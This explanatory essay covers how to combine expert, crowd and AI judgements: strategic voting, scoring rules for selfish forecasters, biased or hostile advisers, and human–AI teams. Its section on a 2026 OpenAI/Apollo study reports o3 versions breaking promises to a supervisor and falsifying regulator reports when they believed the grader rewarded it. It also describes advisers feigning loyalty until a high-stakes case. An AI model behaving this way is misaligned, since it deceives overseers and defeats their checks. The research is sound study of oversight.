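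Experience and confidence are less helpful signs of accuracy than a speciality. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (2024), general practitioners with more years of experience were not reliably more accurate on written cases. More confident doctors were more accurate on those cases, but not when actors played the patients. A practice that let its most senior or most confident doctor decide could therefore easily choose someone other than its most accurate doctor.

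#### Different kinds of error

Whether the crowd wins can also depend on which errors count. In *Enhancing mitosis quantification and detection in meningiomas with computational digital pathology* (2024), pathologists looked for dividing cells in images of brain tumours. Precision is the share of the marked cells that were really dividing, and sensitivity is the share of dividing cells that the pathologists found:

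| Who decided | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Average pathologist | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| Groups of three | 89.7% | 69.9% |
| Groups of 37 | 96.6% | 72.4% |
| Two best individuals | 90.5% | 76.1% |

Large groups beat the two best pathologists on precision, but no group of any size matched them on sensitivity. Different pathologists tend to raise different false alarms, and a vote removes these. But if most pathologists overlook a faint cell, the group's result will omit it too. A hospital that mainly fears missed cells should therefore prefer the two best pathologists, if it can identify them.

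### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Some decisions depend on quantities nobody can measure in time, such as how fast an ice sheet will melt or how dangerous a volcano is. For these, the statistician Roger Cooke developed the *Classical Model*, which gives experts weights according to their performance on test questions:

1. Each expert answers questions from their own field whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a best guess and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.
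2. The analysts score the experts' statistical accuracy, which measures how well their stated probabilities fit what happened. If seven of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, for example, the expert scores very badly, because the chance of this happening to a well-calibrated expert is about one in 110,000.
3. The analysts also score informativeness, which is higher when the ranges are narrower, and multiply the two scores.
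4. Experts whose statistical accuracy is too low get no weight. The others get weights in proportion to their combined scores, and the analysts use these weights to average the experts' probabilities for the questions that matter.

*Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 professional studies were statistically accurate, or well calibrated.

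#### The dispute over out-of-sample tests

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in the same 33 studies. The panels had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 test questions. Performance weights had a higher combined score in 32 of the 33 studies. But the analysts used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them, which favours performance weights for the same reason that hindsight favours the best member.

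Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether the weights also work on new questions. He removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable would occur about one time in five.

Cooke objected that this test is biased against performance weights. When the analysts remove a question that an expert answered badly, the expert's record improves, and the expert then gets more weight on that question.

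Colson and Cooke instead set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the remaining 20%. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight, and they averaged the results over all of them. Performance weights won in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights won in 42.

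Those results are very unlikely to be due to chance, but which weighting is better depends on what one wants from a forecast. Equal weights were more statistically accurate on new questions, with an average score of 0.54, compared with 0.43 for performance weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Performance weights won because their ranges were much narrower. A safety engineer who worries mainly about false confidence could reasonably prefer equal weights.

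The weights made a smaller difference to best guesses. Cooke and colleagues found that the usual method, averaging the experts' best guesses, produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. (They describe the second figure as a 65% reduction in error, but the reduction is about 39%.) Performance weights therefore reduced the error by only about 12% compared with equal weights, and most of the gain came from asking experts how uncertain they were.

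In one question, experts had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of 48 experts' best guesses was 533, but the median of their combined probability distribution was close to 200, with either kind of weight. A few very high guesses can raise an average a lot, but they have much less effect on the median.

### One person, a few people or everyone

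A single expert did better in these elicitation studies than in the forecasts of American economists. Colson and Cooke found that the best expert's answers had a combined score 1.84 times as high as equal weights, but this comparison used the same questions to identify the best expert and to judge them. On new questions, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights still scored twice as high as equal weights in studies where one expert received all the weight, compared with 1.4 times as high in the other studies.

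This is most likely because ability varied so much within the panels. In a typical study, the best expert's score for statistical accuracy was hundreds of thousands of times the worst expert's. Differences in calibration also persisted. When Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel, the shuffled panels almost never produced differences as large as the real ones. A handful of test questions can therefore show whom to trust, at least for similar questions on the same occasion. The economists' rankings, by contrast, changed a lot from one half-year to the next.

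Following one person is best when that person is much more competent than the others and easy to identify. In an example from Mannes and colleagues, when someone's heart stops in a restaurant, the other diners should look for a doctor instead of taking a vote. Averaging everyone is best when members are about equally good, when their errors often go in opposite directions, or when nobody has a useful record. Averaging a small group of the stronger members does well between these extremes, when records are good enough to exclude weak members but not to identify the best one.

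Researchers usually combine the answers of people who worked alone, so the studies leave out discussion, which affects this choice. Committee members who talk to each other may correct mistakes that a vote would leave in place, but they may also follow whoever speaks first, which makes their errors less independent.

### Professional forecasters against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has been comparing crowds and individuals in a series of tournaments called FutureEval. The questions are about events in the next few months, such as election results or petrol prices. Metaculus chose ten professional forecasters for their records on the platform. They compete against bots, programs that use language models to research a question and estimate probabilities.

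Metaculus turns a group into a team by taking the median of its members' forecasts on yes-or-no questions. It then compares two teams with a head-to-head score, which for such questions is

100 × ln(one team's probability for what happened ÷ the other team's probability for what happened).

A score of zero means that the teams did equally well. To avoid choosing the bots with hindsight, Metaculus ranks them all on questions that the professionals don't answer and puts the ten best on the bot team (*FutureEval spring results*, 2026). In spring 2026, six of those ten were also among the ten best bots on the questions they shared with the professionals. Ten bots picked at random from the 173 in the tournament would have included fewer than one of the ten best on average, so the ranking was a useful but imperfect guide to performance on the shared questions.

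*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, after leading by 1.25 points in spring and 20 points a year before that. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 71% whenever the professionals gave it 80%.

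In the spring results, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, until the decline levelled off at about 50 bots. The differences among the smallest teams could easily be chance, but the decline in larger teams was clear. A median ignores a few extreme forecasts, but it can't make up for many weak forecasters.

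#### Individual professionals and their own team

Metaculus also ranks professionals and bots individually, by how much better they did than the other participants. This score also compares logarithms of probabilities, so one can estimate where the professional team would have ranked in spring. The leading bot averaged 20.5 points on the individual ranking and was 4.5 points behind the professional team, which puts the team at about 25:

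| Spring 2026 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best professional | 25.3 |
| Professional team (estimate) | about 25 |
| Second-best professional | 24.1 |
| Average of the ten professionals | 22.6 |
| Leading bot | 20.5 |
| Tenth professional | 18.6 |

The team was therefore about as accurate as the member who turned out to be best, and more accurate than a typical member. The estimate is rough, because the leading bot missed five of the 99 questions and each individual score has a margin of error of about six points or more. Those margins are too wide to be sure that the professional who came first was really the best, so following the team would have been the safer choice.

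The professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts, however, so each individual's score partly reflects what the others knew. The individuals would probably have done worse if they had worked alone. The team might have done better or worse, since discussion spreads good information but can also spread mistakes.

In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring. The bots have improved, but their number also grew from 173 to 274, which made it more likely that some bot would do very well by luck. The four professionals who still beat every bot were known only after the questions had closed.

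## Experts who vote strategically or want something else

The voting rules compared so far assume that members report what they believe, but members can have reasons not to. A member who shares the group's goal may see that voting against their own opinion would make the group more accurate. A member who wants influence may give whatever answers earn the most weight. A misaligned expert, whose goal differs from the group's, may give bad advice on purpose. A better voting rule prevents strategic voting, and better scoring prevents much of the misreporting for influence, but neither makes a misaligned expert trustworthy.

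### Voting against one's own opinion to help the group

Suppose a panel of eleven doctors decides by simple majority whether patients have a disease. Each doctor is right 60% of the time, and 65% of the patients have the disease. One doctor thinks a certain patient is healthy. That doctor's vote changes the decision only if the other ten split five to five, so the doctor can assume they did. Those ten votes cancel out, leaving the starting odds of 65 to 35 in favour of disease and the doctor's own opinion, which favours health by 1.5 to 1. Together, these make disease more likely by 1.24 to 1, so a doctor who wants the panel to be right should vote that the patient has the disease, despite thinking the patient is healthy.

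If only one doctor does this, the panel's accuracy rises from 75.3% to 76.4%. But if all eleven reason this way, they always vote "present", so their votes contain no information and the panel is right only 65% of the time. The example follows *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996), which showed that honest voting by everyone may not be rational even if all members want the same thing. Most earlier proofs of the jury theorem had assumed honest voting.

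Simple majority causes the trouble on this panel because it doesn't account for most patients being ill. Under the optimal rule, the panel chooses "absent" only if at least seven doctors vote for it. No doctor can then help the panel by voting against their own opinion, and the panel is right 77.2% of the time.

Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, give a short proof that honest voting is an equilibrium under every optimal rule, meaning that nobody can improve the decision by departing from it while the others are honest. Suppose a rule is optimal when everyone votes honestly, yet one member could make the group more accurate by sometimes voting against their opinion. The group could then change the rule so that the vote counter alters that member's honest vote in the same way. The new rule would be more accurate than the optimal one, which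 is impossible. Honest voting is therefore an equilibrium under log-odds weights with the right constants, because that rule is optimal.

Equal votes offer no such guarantee when competence differs, even if the group has chosen the best threshold. In one of Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's examples, a committee has an expert who is always right and a second member who is nearly always right. One option is slightly more likely to be correct from the start, and it wins ties. The second member should always vote for the less likely option. If the expert also favours it, it wins by two votes to none, and if the expert favours the other option, the vote ties and that option wins. The committee is then always right, because the expert decides every case.

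A single member gains nothing by voting strategically when the two options are equally likely to be right, equally harmful to choose wrongly and equally easy to recognise as right, and the voting rule treats them alike. A tie among the other members is then just as probable whichever option is right, so supposing a tie gives a member no information about which one is. The basic model meets these conditions, so the result holds there whatever the members' weights, although two members acting together can still gain.

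Strategic voting need not make a group less accurate, even under a badly chosen rule. McLennan pointed out in 1998 that when members share a goal, the combination of voting strategies most likely to produce the right decision must be an equilibrium, because if any member could do better by changing strategy, the whole group would do better and the combination would not have been the best. That equilibrium is at least as accurate as honest voting. For the panel of eleven under simple majority, one equilibrium has one doctor always voting "present" and the other ten voting honestly, which gives an accuracy of 76.4%. But the group may not reach a good equilibrium. All eleven always voting "present" is also an equilibrium, since no single doctor can then change the result.

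#### Unanimous juries

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that strategic voting can defeat the purpose of requiring a jury to be unanimous to convict. Many people expect this rule to protect the innocent, while also acquitting more of the guilty. But a juror who thinks the defendant innocent can change the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. If they do, they have probably seen something that points to guilt, so the juror may vote to convict too.

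Suppose each of twelve jurors is right 80% of the time, guilt and innocence are equally likely, and both mistakes are equally bad. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent should always vote to convict if the others vote honestly, but should vote to acquit if the others always convict, because their votes then give no information about guilt. In the equilibrium where all jurors follow the same strategy, such a juror votes to convict 81% of the time.

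| Jury of twelve | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, honest votes | almost none | 93.1% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | 13.9% | 37.2% |
| Seven votes to convict, honest votes | 0.4% | 1.9% |

The rate of wrongful convictions rises with jury size, from 11.9% with six jurors toward a limit of 15.7%. It never falls to zero, which *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls the "Jury Paradox".

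There is some evidence that people vote this way. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, groups of three or six faced a similar decision, and under unanimity a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. But real jurors talk before they vote, and a divided jury may lead to a mistrial instead of an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds these features to the model and finds general conditions under which honest voting is again an equilibrium and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule. The paradox therefore applies more to votes taken without discussion, under a rule that strongly favors one outcome, than to actual courts.

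### Misreporting to gain influence

When a group weights experts by their track records, the experts gain a motive to give answers that increase their future weight. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, had in mind pollsters, whose income may depend on the ratings that the website FiveThirtyEight gave them. In their model, experts report probabilities and want as much weight as possible.

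Suppose the group measures an expert's error as the distance between the reported probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, and reduces the expert's weight in proportion. An expert who believes that an event has probability b and reports p then expects an error of

b(1 − p) + (1 − b)p = b + (1 − 2b)p.

This is a straight line in p, so an expert who thinks the event less likely than not does best to report 0, and one who thinks it more likely does best to report 1. Suppose one expert thinks the event has a 0.49 chance of happening and another is certain it will happen. Their average belief is about 0.75, but they report 0 and 1, so the group sees a tie.

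Squaring the distance solves this problem. The expected error is then b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p², which is smallest when p equals b. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*. But a group that really does care about the plain distance can't simply switch to squares, because its aim is then to do nearly as well as the best expert by the plain distance. Roughgarden and Schrijvers worked out how large the group's total error can become in the long run, as a multiple of the best expert's:

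| Method | Experts | Group's error relative to the best expert's |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weighted majority | honest | at most 2 times |
| Standard weighted majority | selfish | 4 times in bad cases |
| Weighted majority with a proper scoring rule | selfish | at most 3.41 times |
| Standard randomised method | honest | about equal |
| Randomised method with a proper scoring rule | selfish | at most 2.62 times |

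They also proved that, under mild conditions, no method of this type can reduce regret per round to zero when experts are selfish and the group cares about the plain distance. To make an unsure expert report ½, the group must reward that report more than a confident guess that is right half the time, even though the two are equally good by the plain distance. An expert who keeps reporting ½ therefore gains more weight than equally accurate colleagues, and can then mislead the group with confident mistakes.

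These are worst cases. In a simulation with ten experts and 10,000 rounds, proper scoring rules brought the group's error to within about 2% of the best expert's, while the error under the standard method remained 15% to 20% above the best expert's.

#### Influence as a share of the total

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, object that an expert's influence depends on their share of the total weight, so doubling everyone's weight changes no one's influence. When experts care about their share, even a proper scoring rule is not enough to keep them honest under the standard methods.

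The problem also affects plain yes-or-no votes. Ten doctors with equal weights vote on whether a disease is present, and the group halves the weight of any doctor who is wrong. Nine vote "present". The tenth agrees, but is only 55% sure. If the tenth votes with the others, all ten are right or wrong together, so the tenth's share of the total weight stays at 10%. If the tenth votes "absent", that share falls to 5.3% if the disease is present and rises to 18.2% if it is absent. Given the tenth's 55% confidence, the expected share is 11.1%, so the tenth can expect to gain influence by contradicting the majority.

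Freeman and colleagues' solution is to treat shares as stakes in a bet among the experts. After each round, an expert's new share is

old share × [1 − η(own loss − average loss)],

where η is a small fixed number and the average counts each expert's loss in proportion to their share. The new shares always add up to one. Experts can't affect other people's losses, so the only way to raise their own expected share is to lower their own expected loss, and with a proper scoring rule that means reporting what they believe. With η at ½, the tenth doctor's average share after voting "absent" would be 9.55%, which is worse than the 10% from an honest vote.

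The method's regret is at most 2√(T ln n) for n experts and T rounds, the same limit as for standard randomised weighted majority. So when the group sees every expert's forecast and uses a proper score, it can give experts a reason to forecast honestly without weakening that guarantee. If the group sees only the forecast of the expert it consults, the proven limit for the method that encourages honesty grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T.

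Freeman and colleagues tried their method on forecasts of 267 American football games. Its regret was almost the same as that of a standard multiplicative weights method, though Hedge did better than both. The test shows that the method learns well from a given set of forecasts, but not that it makes people more honest, because the forecasters had been competing on FiveThirtyEight's leaderboard.

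The guarantee of honesty covers only experts who think one round ahead. Experts who plan further can sometimes gain by misreporting, although the gains in Freeman and colleagues' examples were negligible. They also describe a method that keeps these experts honest. It holds a lottery after every event, with better odds for more accurate experts, and follows the expert who has won the most lotteries. They could not prove that its regret per round approaches zero over time, and it did worse than their main method on the football data.

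Sadeghi and Fazel (2023), in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, extend this work to groups that choose several experts at once. They add random noise to each expert's total loss and pick the experts with the lowest results. This avoids treating every possible committee as a single expert, which would be impractical because there are 17 trillion ways to choose ten people from 100. Experts have little to gain from misreporting if the noise comes from a Laplace distribution, where large values are fairly common, but this guarantee fails with a normal distribution. For groups that mainly need at least one committee member to be right, they fill each seat using a separate copy of a method for choosing one expert that rewards honest reporting.

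All these methods assume that experts care about their influence and not about what the group decides.

### Advice from an expert with a known bias

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of biased advice in 1982. In a medical version, a specialist knows the best dose of a drug for a patient, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The doctor in charge wants to give that dose but doesn't know what it is. The specialist would like the patient to receive 0.1 more, perhaps because the manufacturer pays for the advice, and the doctor knows about this bias. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the dose given and the dose they want. The specialist can say anything, and the doctor can't check it.

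In this situation, the specialist can't credibly name an exact dose. If the doctor believed every number, the specialist would add 0.1, and if the doctor subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the specialist would add 0.2. But vague advice can be credible. In the most informative equilibrium, the specialist says "low" when the best dose is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise, and the doctor gives 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. When the best dose is 0.3, the specialist wants 0.4, which is equally far from both doses, and so has no reason to shift the boundary. A smaller bias allows finer categories. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the advice contains no information.

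The doctor's average squared error is 0.083 without advice and 0.031 with it. If the doctor lets the specialist decide, every dose is 0.1 too high and the error is only 0.010. In this model, deferring to the specialist beats asking for advice whenever the bias is below about 0.29, because the doctor loses more from the vagueness of the advice than from the bias. This supports the expert rule, but only when the group knows that the expert's aims are close to its own.

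### A cap on trust

A group often doesn't know what an expert wants. An adviser who is probably loyal is more dangerous than one known to be hostile, who does no harm because the group can reverse the advice.

Suppose an adviser can identify the right option with probability p, but works against the group with probability d and then recommends whichever option it believes to be wrong. It gives the right advice if it is loyal and correct, or hostile and mistaken, so its expected competence is

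p̄ = (1 − d)p + d(1 − p).

For a single decision, the best weight is the log-odds of expected competence. As long as d is below one half, p̄ rises with p, but it can't exceed 1 − d, the value for an adviser who always knows the answer. The adviser's weight therefore can't exceed

ln((1 − d)/d),

however able it is. The table shows what this means for an adviser with an accuracy of 0.99. The last column gives the number of independent colleagues at 0.6 who, if they all disagree with the adviser, should overrule it:

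| Probability d of hostility | Expected competence | Weight | Cap for any adviser | Colleagues needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 4.60 | none | 12 |
| 0.001 | 0.989 | 4.50 | 6.91 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 3.90 | 4.60 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.892 | 2.11 | 2.20 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 0.745 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 3 |

With d at 0.1, an adviser with accuracy 0.99 counts as one with accuracy 0.892. Raising the adviser's accuracy to 0.9999 would add less than 0.1 to their weight, while halving d would add about 0.66. Beyond a certain level of skill, a group therefore gains more from finding out what an adviser wants than from finding a more accurate one. If six independent colleagues with accuracy 0.6 sit on the panel, no adviser with d at 0.1 should have the power to decide alone.

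The formula depends on a good estimate of d, which is much harder to measure than accuracy. d should also be the probability of hostility in the case at hand, because an adviser who is perfectly reliable on routine questions may have a strong reason to mislead the group on a question that affects the adviser's own interests.

A unanimous verdict can be suspicious if someone may have bribed or threatened the whole court. Suppose 23 judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, but there is a 1% chance that someone forces them all to convict. An honest court would convict a guilty defendant unanimously only 0.6% of the time, so a unanimous conviction raises the odds of guilt from even to just 1.6 to 1. A 22 to 1 vote to convict is overwhelming evidence of guilt, because a controlled court would have had no dissenter. *When consensus acquits* shows that the best rule can then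 be to acquit when all the judges vote to convict, and gives the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, as an example of a court with this rule.

### Many decisions and a long record

An expected competence of 0.892 understates the danger when one adviser makes many decisions. Suppose the adviser rules on 100 cases and nobody learns the outcomes. If the risk of hostility were 10% in each case, independent of the others, the adviser would get about 11 cases wrong, and rarely more than 20. But hostility may be a lasting trait of the adviser, in which case the errors don't average out. There is then a 90% chance of about one wrong decision and a 10% chance of about 99. The average is still 11, but a hospital that could cope with 11 wrong diagnoses might not cope with 99.

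If the group does learn the outcomes, it can quickly expose an adviser who gives bad advice from the start. A single wrong answer in the first case raises the probability of hostility from 10% to 92%, because a loyal adviser errs only once in 100 cases. A patient hostile adviser avoids this by giving good advice until an important case comes along. Suppose half of all hostile advisers are patient. A long run of correct answers rules out the impatient ones but cannot distinguish a patient adviser from a loyal one. The probability of hostility therefore never falls below about 5%, and the cap on the adviser's weight never rises above 2.89.

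The standard learning algorithms have no such cap. Suppose a panel uses weighted majority and cuts a member's weight by 30% after each mistake. Over 100 cases, the adviser errs once and each of four junior doctors errs 40 times. If the adviser then starts giving wrong answers on purpose, it still outweighs all four juniors combined for almost 60 more cases, and the panel makes nearly 60 wrong decisions in a row. The panel's regret is still close to zero, because the adviser has the best overall record even after those mistakes. Methods designed for changing experts would drop the adviser after a few errors, but it may need only one if it has waited for a decision that matters to it.

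### Evidence from models that aim at their grader

Developers train AI models partly by having an automated grader score their answers and reinforcing whatever scores well. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Its behaviour is the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so developers can't tell from a good record which one the model learned.

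In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to separate the two. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents each, such as memos and news articles. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other read the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so that the model had no described behaviour to imitate.

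The design depends on the conflict between the two parties. If a model learned only that the grader likes a certain style of code, it might adopt that style because it inferred that users like it too. Setting the grader against the leadership let the researchers see whose wishes the model followed.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its programming task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

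| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted would earn a good grade. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern. The researchers also tested neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 kinds of task, the late version sided with the grader more than the early version did, while its preferences between the other parties changed much less.

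In the fuller account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models they had trained to please the user, the grader or the leadership. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please. Its main failure was with the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The method also detected a change in a model whose training by Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had taught it to cheat on programming tests. On one choice of coding style, that model followed the grader by a margin of 86 percentage points, up from 33 before the training.

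The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks. The invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways, and more capable models may notice that someone has planted a belief. The tested versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't show how often a released model would behave like this.

A model that aims for its grader's approval isn't hostile, and it may give excellent advice whenever it expects somebody to check. Its record on checked cases is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave when it expects no check. A group can get better evidence by auditing cases at random, if the adviser can't tell in advance which ones. This doesn't work for decisions whose outcomes nobody can ever verify, so there the group has to rely on other evidence about the adviser's goals.

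## How much human votes add to a highly capable AI

Suppose a group has good reason to think that an AI shares its aims, and the AI picks the right one of two options 99% of the time. Its log-odds weight of 4.60 equals that of 11.3 people with a competence of 0.6. If all errors are independent, the expert rule is best with up to 11 human voters. In a larger group, the people should overrule the AI when those who disagree with it outnumber those who agree by at least 12.

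### One AI against a crowd

How often people reach that lead depends on how many of them there are:

| Independent people at 0.6 | Simple majority of the people | AI and people with the best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 75.3% | 99.0% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 99.05% |
| 51 | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| 201 | 99.8% | 99.97% |

A crowd of 101 people is less accurate than the AI, but the crowd and the AI together make about a quarter as many errors as the AI alone. The crowd overrules the AI in 80% of the cases where the AI is wrong, and in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases where it is right.

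Among 1,000 people, about 600 will usually be right and 400 wrong, a lead of 200 votes. The AI's 11.3 votes can change the result only if the people split almost evenly, which happens on fewer than one question in a billion. Even an AI that erred only once in a million questions would make little difference, because it would have the weight of 34 people, far below the expected lead.

Shared errors reverse this result. If people who are each right 60% of the time have a hidden correlation of 0.2, even a very large crowd is right only about 71% of the time. Assuming the AI's errors are independent of the crowd's, the group should follow the AI unless more than 98% of the crowd disagrees. That happens on about four questions in a million, and the crowd is right on only slightly more than half of those, so its votes add practically nothing to the AI's accuracy.

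A group that wrongly treats these people as independent voters is less accurate than one that follows only the AI. With 1,000 people, one side nearly always leads by at least 12 votes, enough to outweigh the AI, so the group follows the majority and is right about 72% of the time. That is 27 percentage points lower than if it had followed the AI alone.

The choice between the AI and the crowd therefore depends more on whether people err independently than on how accurate the AI is. Even an AI that is right 90% of the time should overrule the crowd with shared errors unless more than 83% of the crowd disagrees with it. If each person is right 60% of the time, a hidden correlation of only about 0.012 is enough to keep even an unlimited crowd from being right more than 99% of the time.

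### Voters who consult the same AI

People who would otherwise err independently may stop doing so once they can all ask the same AI. Suppose 101 people decide by simple majority. Some of them ask the AI and vote as it advises, while the rest judge for themselves with a competence of 0.6:

| Voters who copy the AI | How often the majority is right | How often the majority is right when the AI is wrong |
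|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 81% |
| 20 | 99.3% | 34% |
| 30 | 99.0% | 3% |
| 51 or more | 99.0% | never |

A little copying helps because ten copiers give the AI ten votes, which is close to its best weight of 11.3. But with 30 copiers, the majority agrees with the AI on 99.97% of questions, so the group is in effect following the expert rule, even though 71 of its 101 members never consulted the AI. In a very large electorate, the AI decides every question once more than one voter in six copies it, as an opinion leader would.

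The vote count may not show that some voters copied the AI. Without any AI, a typical result is 61 to 40 for the right option. If 30 voters copy the AI and it is wrong, a typical result is 58 to 43 for the wrong option, which looks like an ordinary vote in which most people judged for themselves.

Records of individual accuracy can make matters worse, as they did with the junior doctors who repeated one radiologist's report. Someone who always copies the AI is right 99% of the time, so a group that weights votes by competence would count the AI's opinion at full weight once for each copier.

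A group can avoid this by having members record their opinions before they see the AI's, and counting the AI as a separate member. The group can then choose how much weight to give the AI, which would otherwise depend on how many people consulted it.

### People and AI deciding together

In experiments, whether people improve on an AI depends largely on how the two opinions are combined. Often a person sees the AI's advice and then makes the final decision. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured how well people and the AI did alone and together. A person had the final say in more than 95% of the human–AI systems in these experiments.

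Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, combining the two improved on the people's results by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding people made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

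| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the errors were independent, at least one of the person and the AI would be right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. People came close to the best possible result on the birds, but on the reviews they did worse than if they had always accepted the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

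The more accurate the AI, the better a person must judge when to overrule it. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99%, they disagree on about 40% of questions, and the AI is right in 98.5% of those disagreements. If the person overrules it in one disagreement out of ten, chosen at random, accuracy falls from 99% to 95.1%. The person can improve on the AI only by overruling it on questions where their own judgement is right more than 99% of the time. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, note that people with a more accurate AI can improve by always following its advice, which raises the question of why they should be involved at all, legal and ethical reasons aside.

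Some specialists judge well when to follow an AI. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 videos of real colonoscopies, with and without an AI's advice. Correct advice influenced them considerably more than wrong advice did, and with the AI's help they were more accurate than either they or the AI alone. Outperforming both seems to be uncommon. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that in a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies, teams of clinicians and AI did so less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

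#### Learning when to rely on the AI

People may do badly in these experiments because they have no chance to learn how good the AI is. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. A typical study gave people about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions in which people found out whether they had been right.

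When people received such feedback, the combination did about as well as the better of the two alone, or slightly better. The difference was clearest in studies where the AI explained its answers. With explanations and feedback, the combination scored 0.30 standard deviations above the better of the two, though the true effect could be zero. With explanations but no feedback, it scored 0.31 below. An explanation can make a wrong answer sound convincing, and people who never learn the outcome can't find out which explanations to distrust.

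None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so something else about the studies may explain the difference. In three studies that recorded every decision, Berger and colleagues also found that people gradually learned to side with the more accurate AI when they had useful signals of its reliability. Learning to defer can bring a team up to the AI's accuracy, but to exceed it, people must also learn which of the AI's answers to reject.

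#### Letting a computer combine the opinions

The results are better when a computer combines opinions that people and AI formed separately, and nobody has the final say. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written medical cases and more than 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses from doctors. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, diagnosed the same cases. The computer weighted each model by its accuracy on a fifth of the cases and gave all doctors the same weight. The researchers then tested the combinations on the remaining cases.

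Adding a single doctor improved every model, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average doctor. A lone doctor could never outweigh a better model in a two-option vote, but here the answers were ranked lists, and a second choice earned half as many points as a first. Suppose a model with a weight of 1 ranks diagnosis A first and B second, while a doctor with a weight of 0.7 ranks B first and doesn't mention A. Then A gets 1 point and B gets 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2, so the doctor's vote makes B the top diagnosis.

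The doctors helped because they made different mistakes from the models. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual doctor had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, and groups of five doctors in 55% to 65%. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong diagnosis more often than a model and a doctor who were both wrong.

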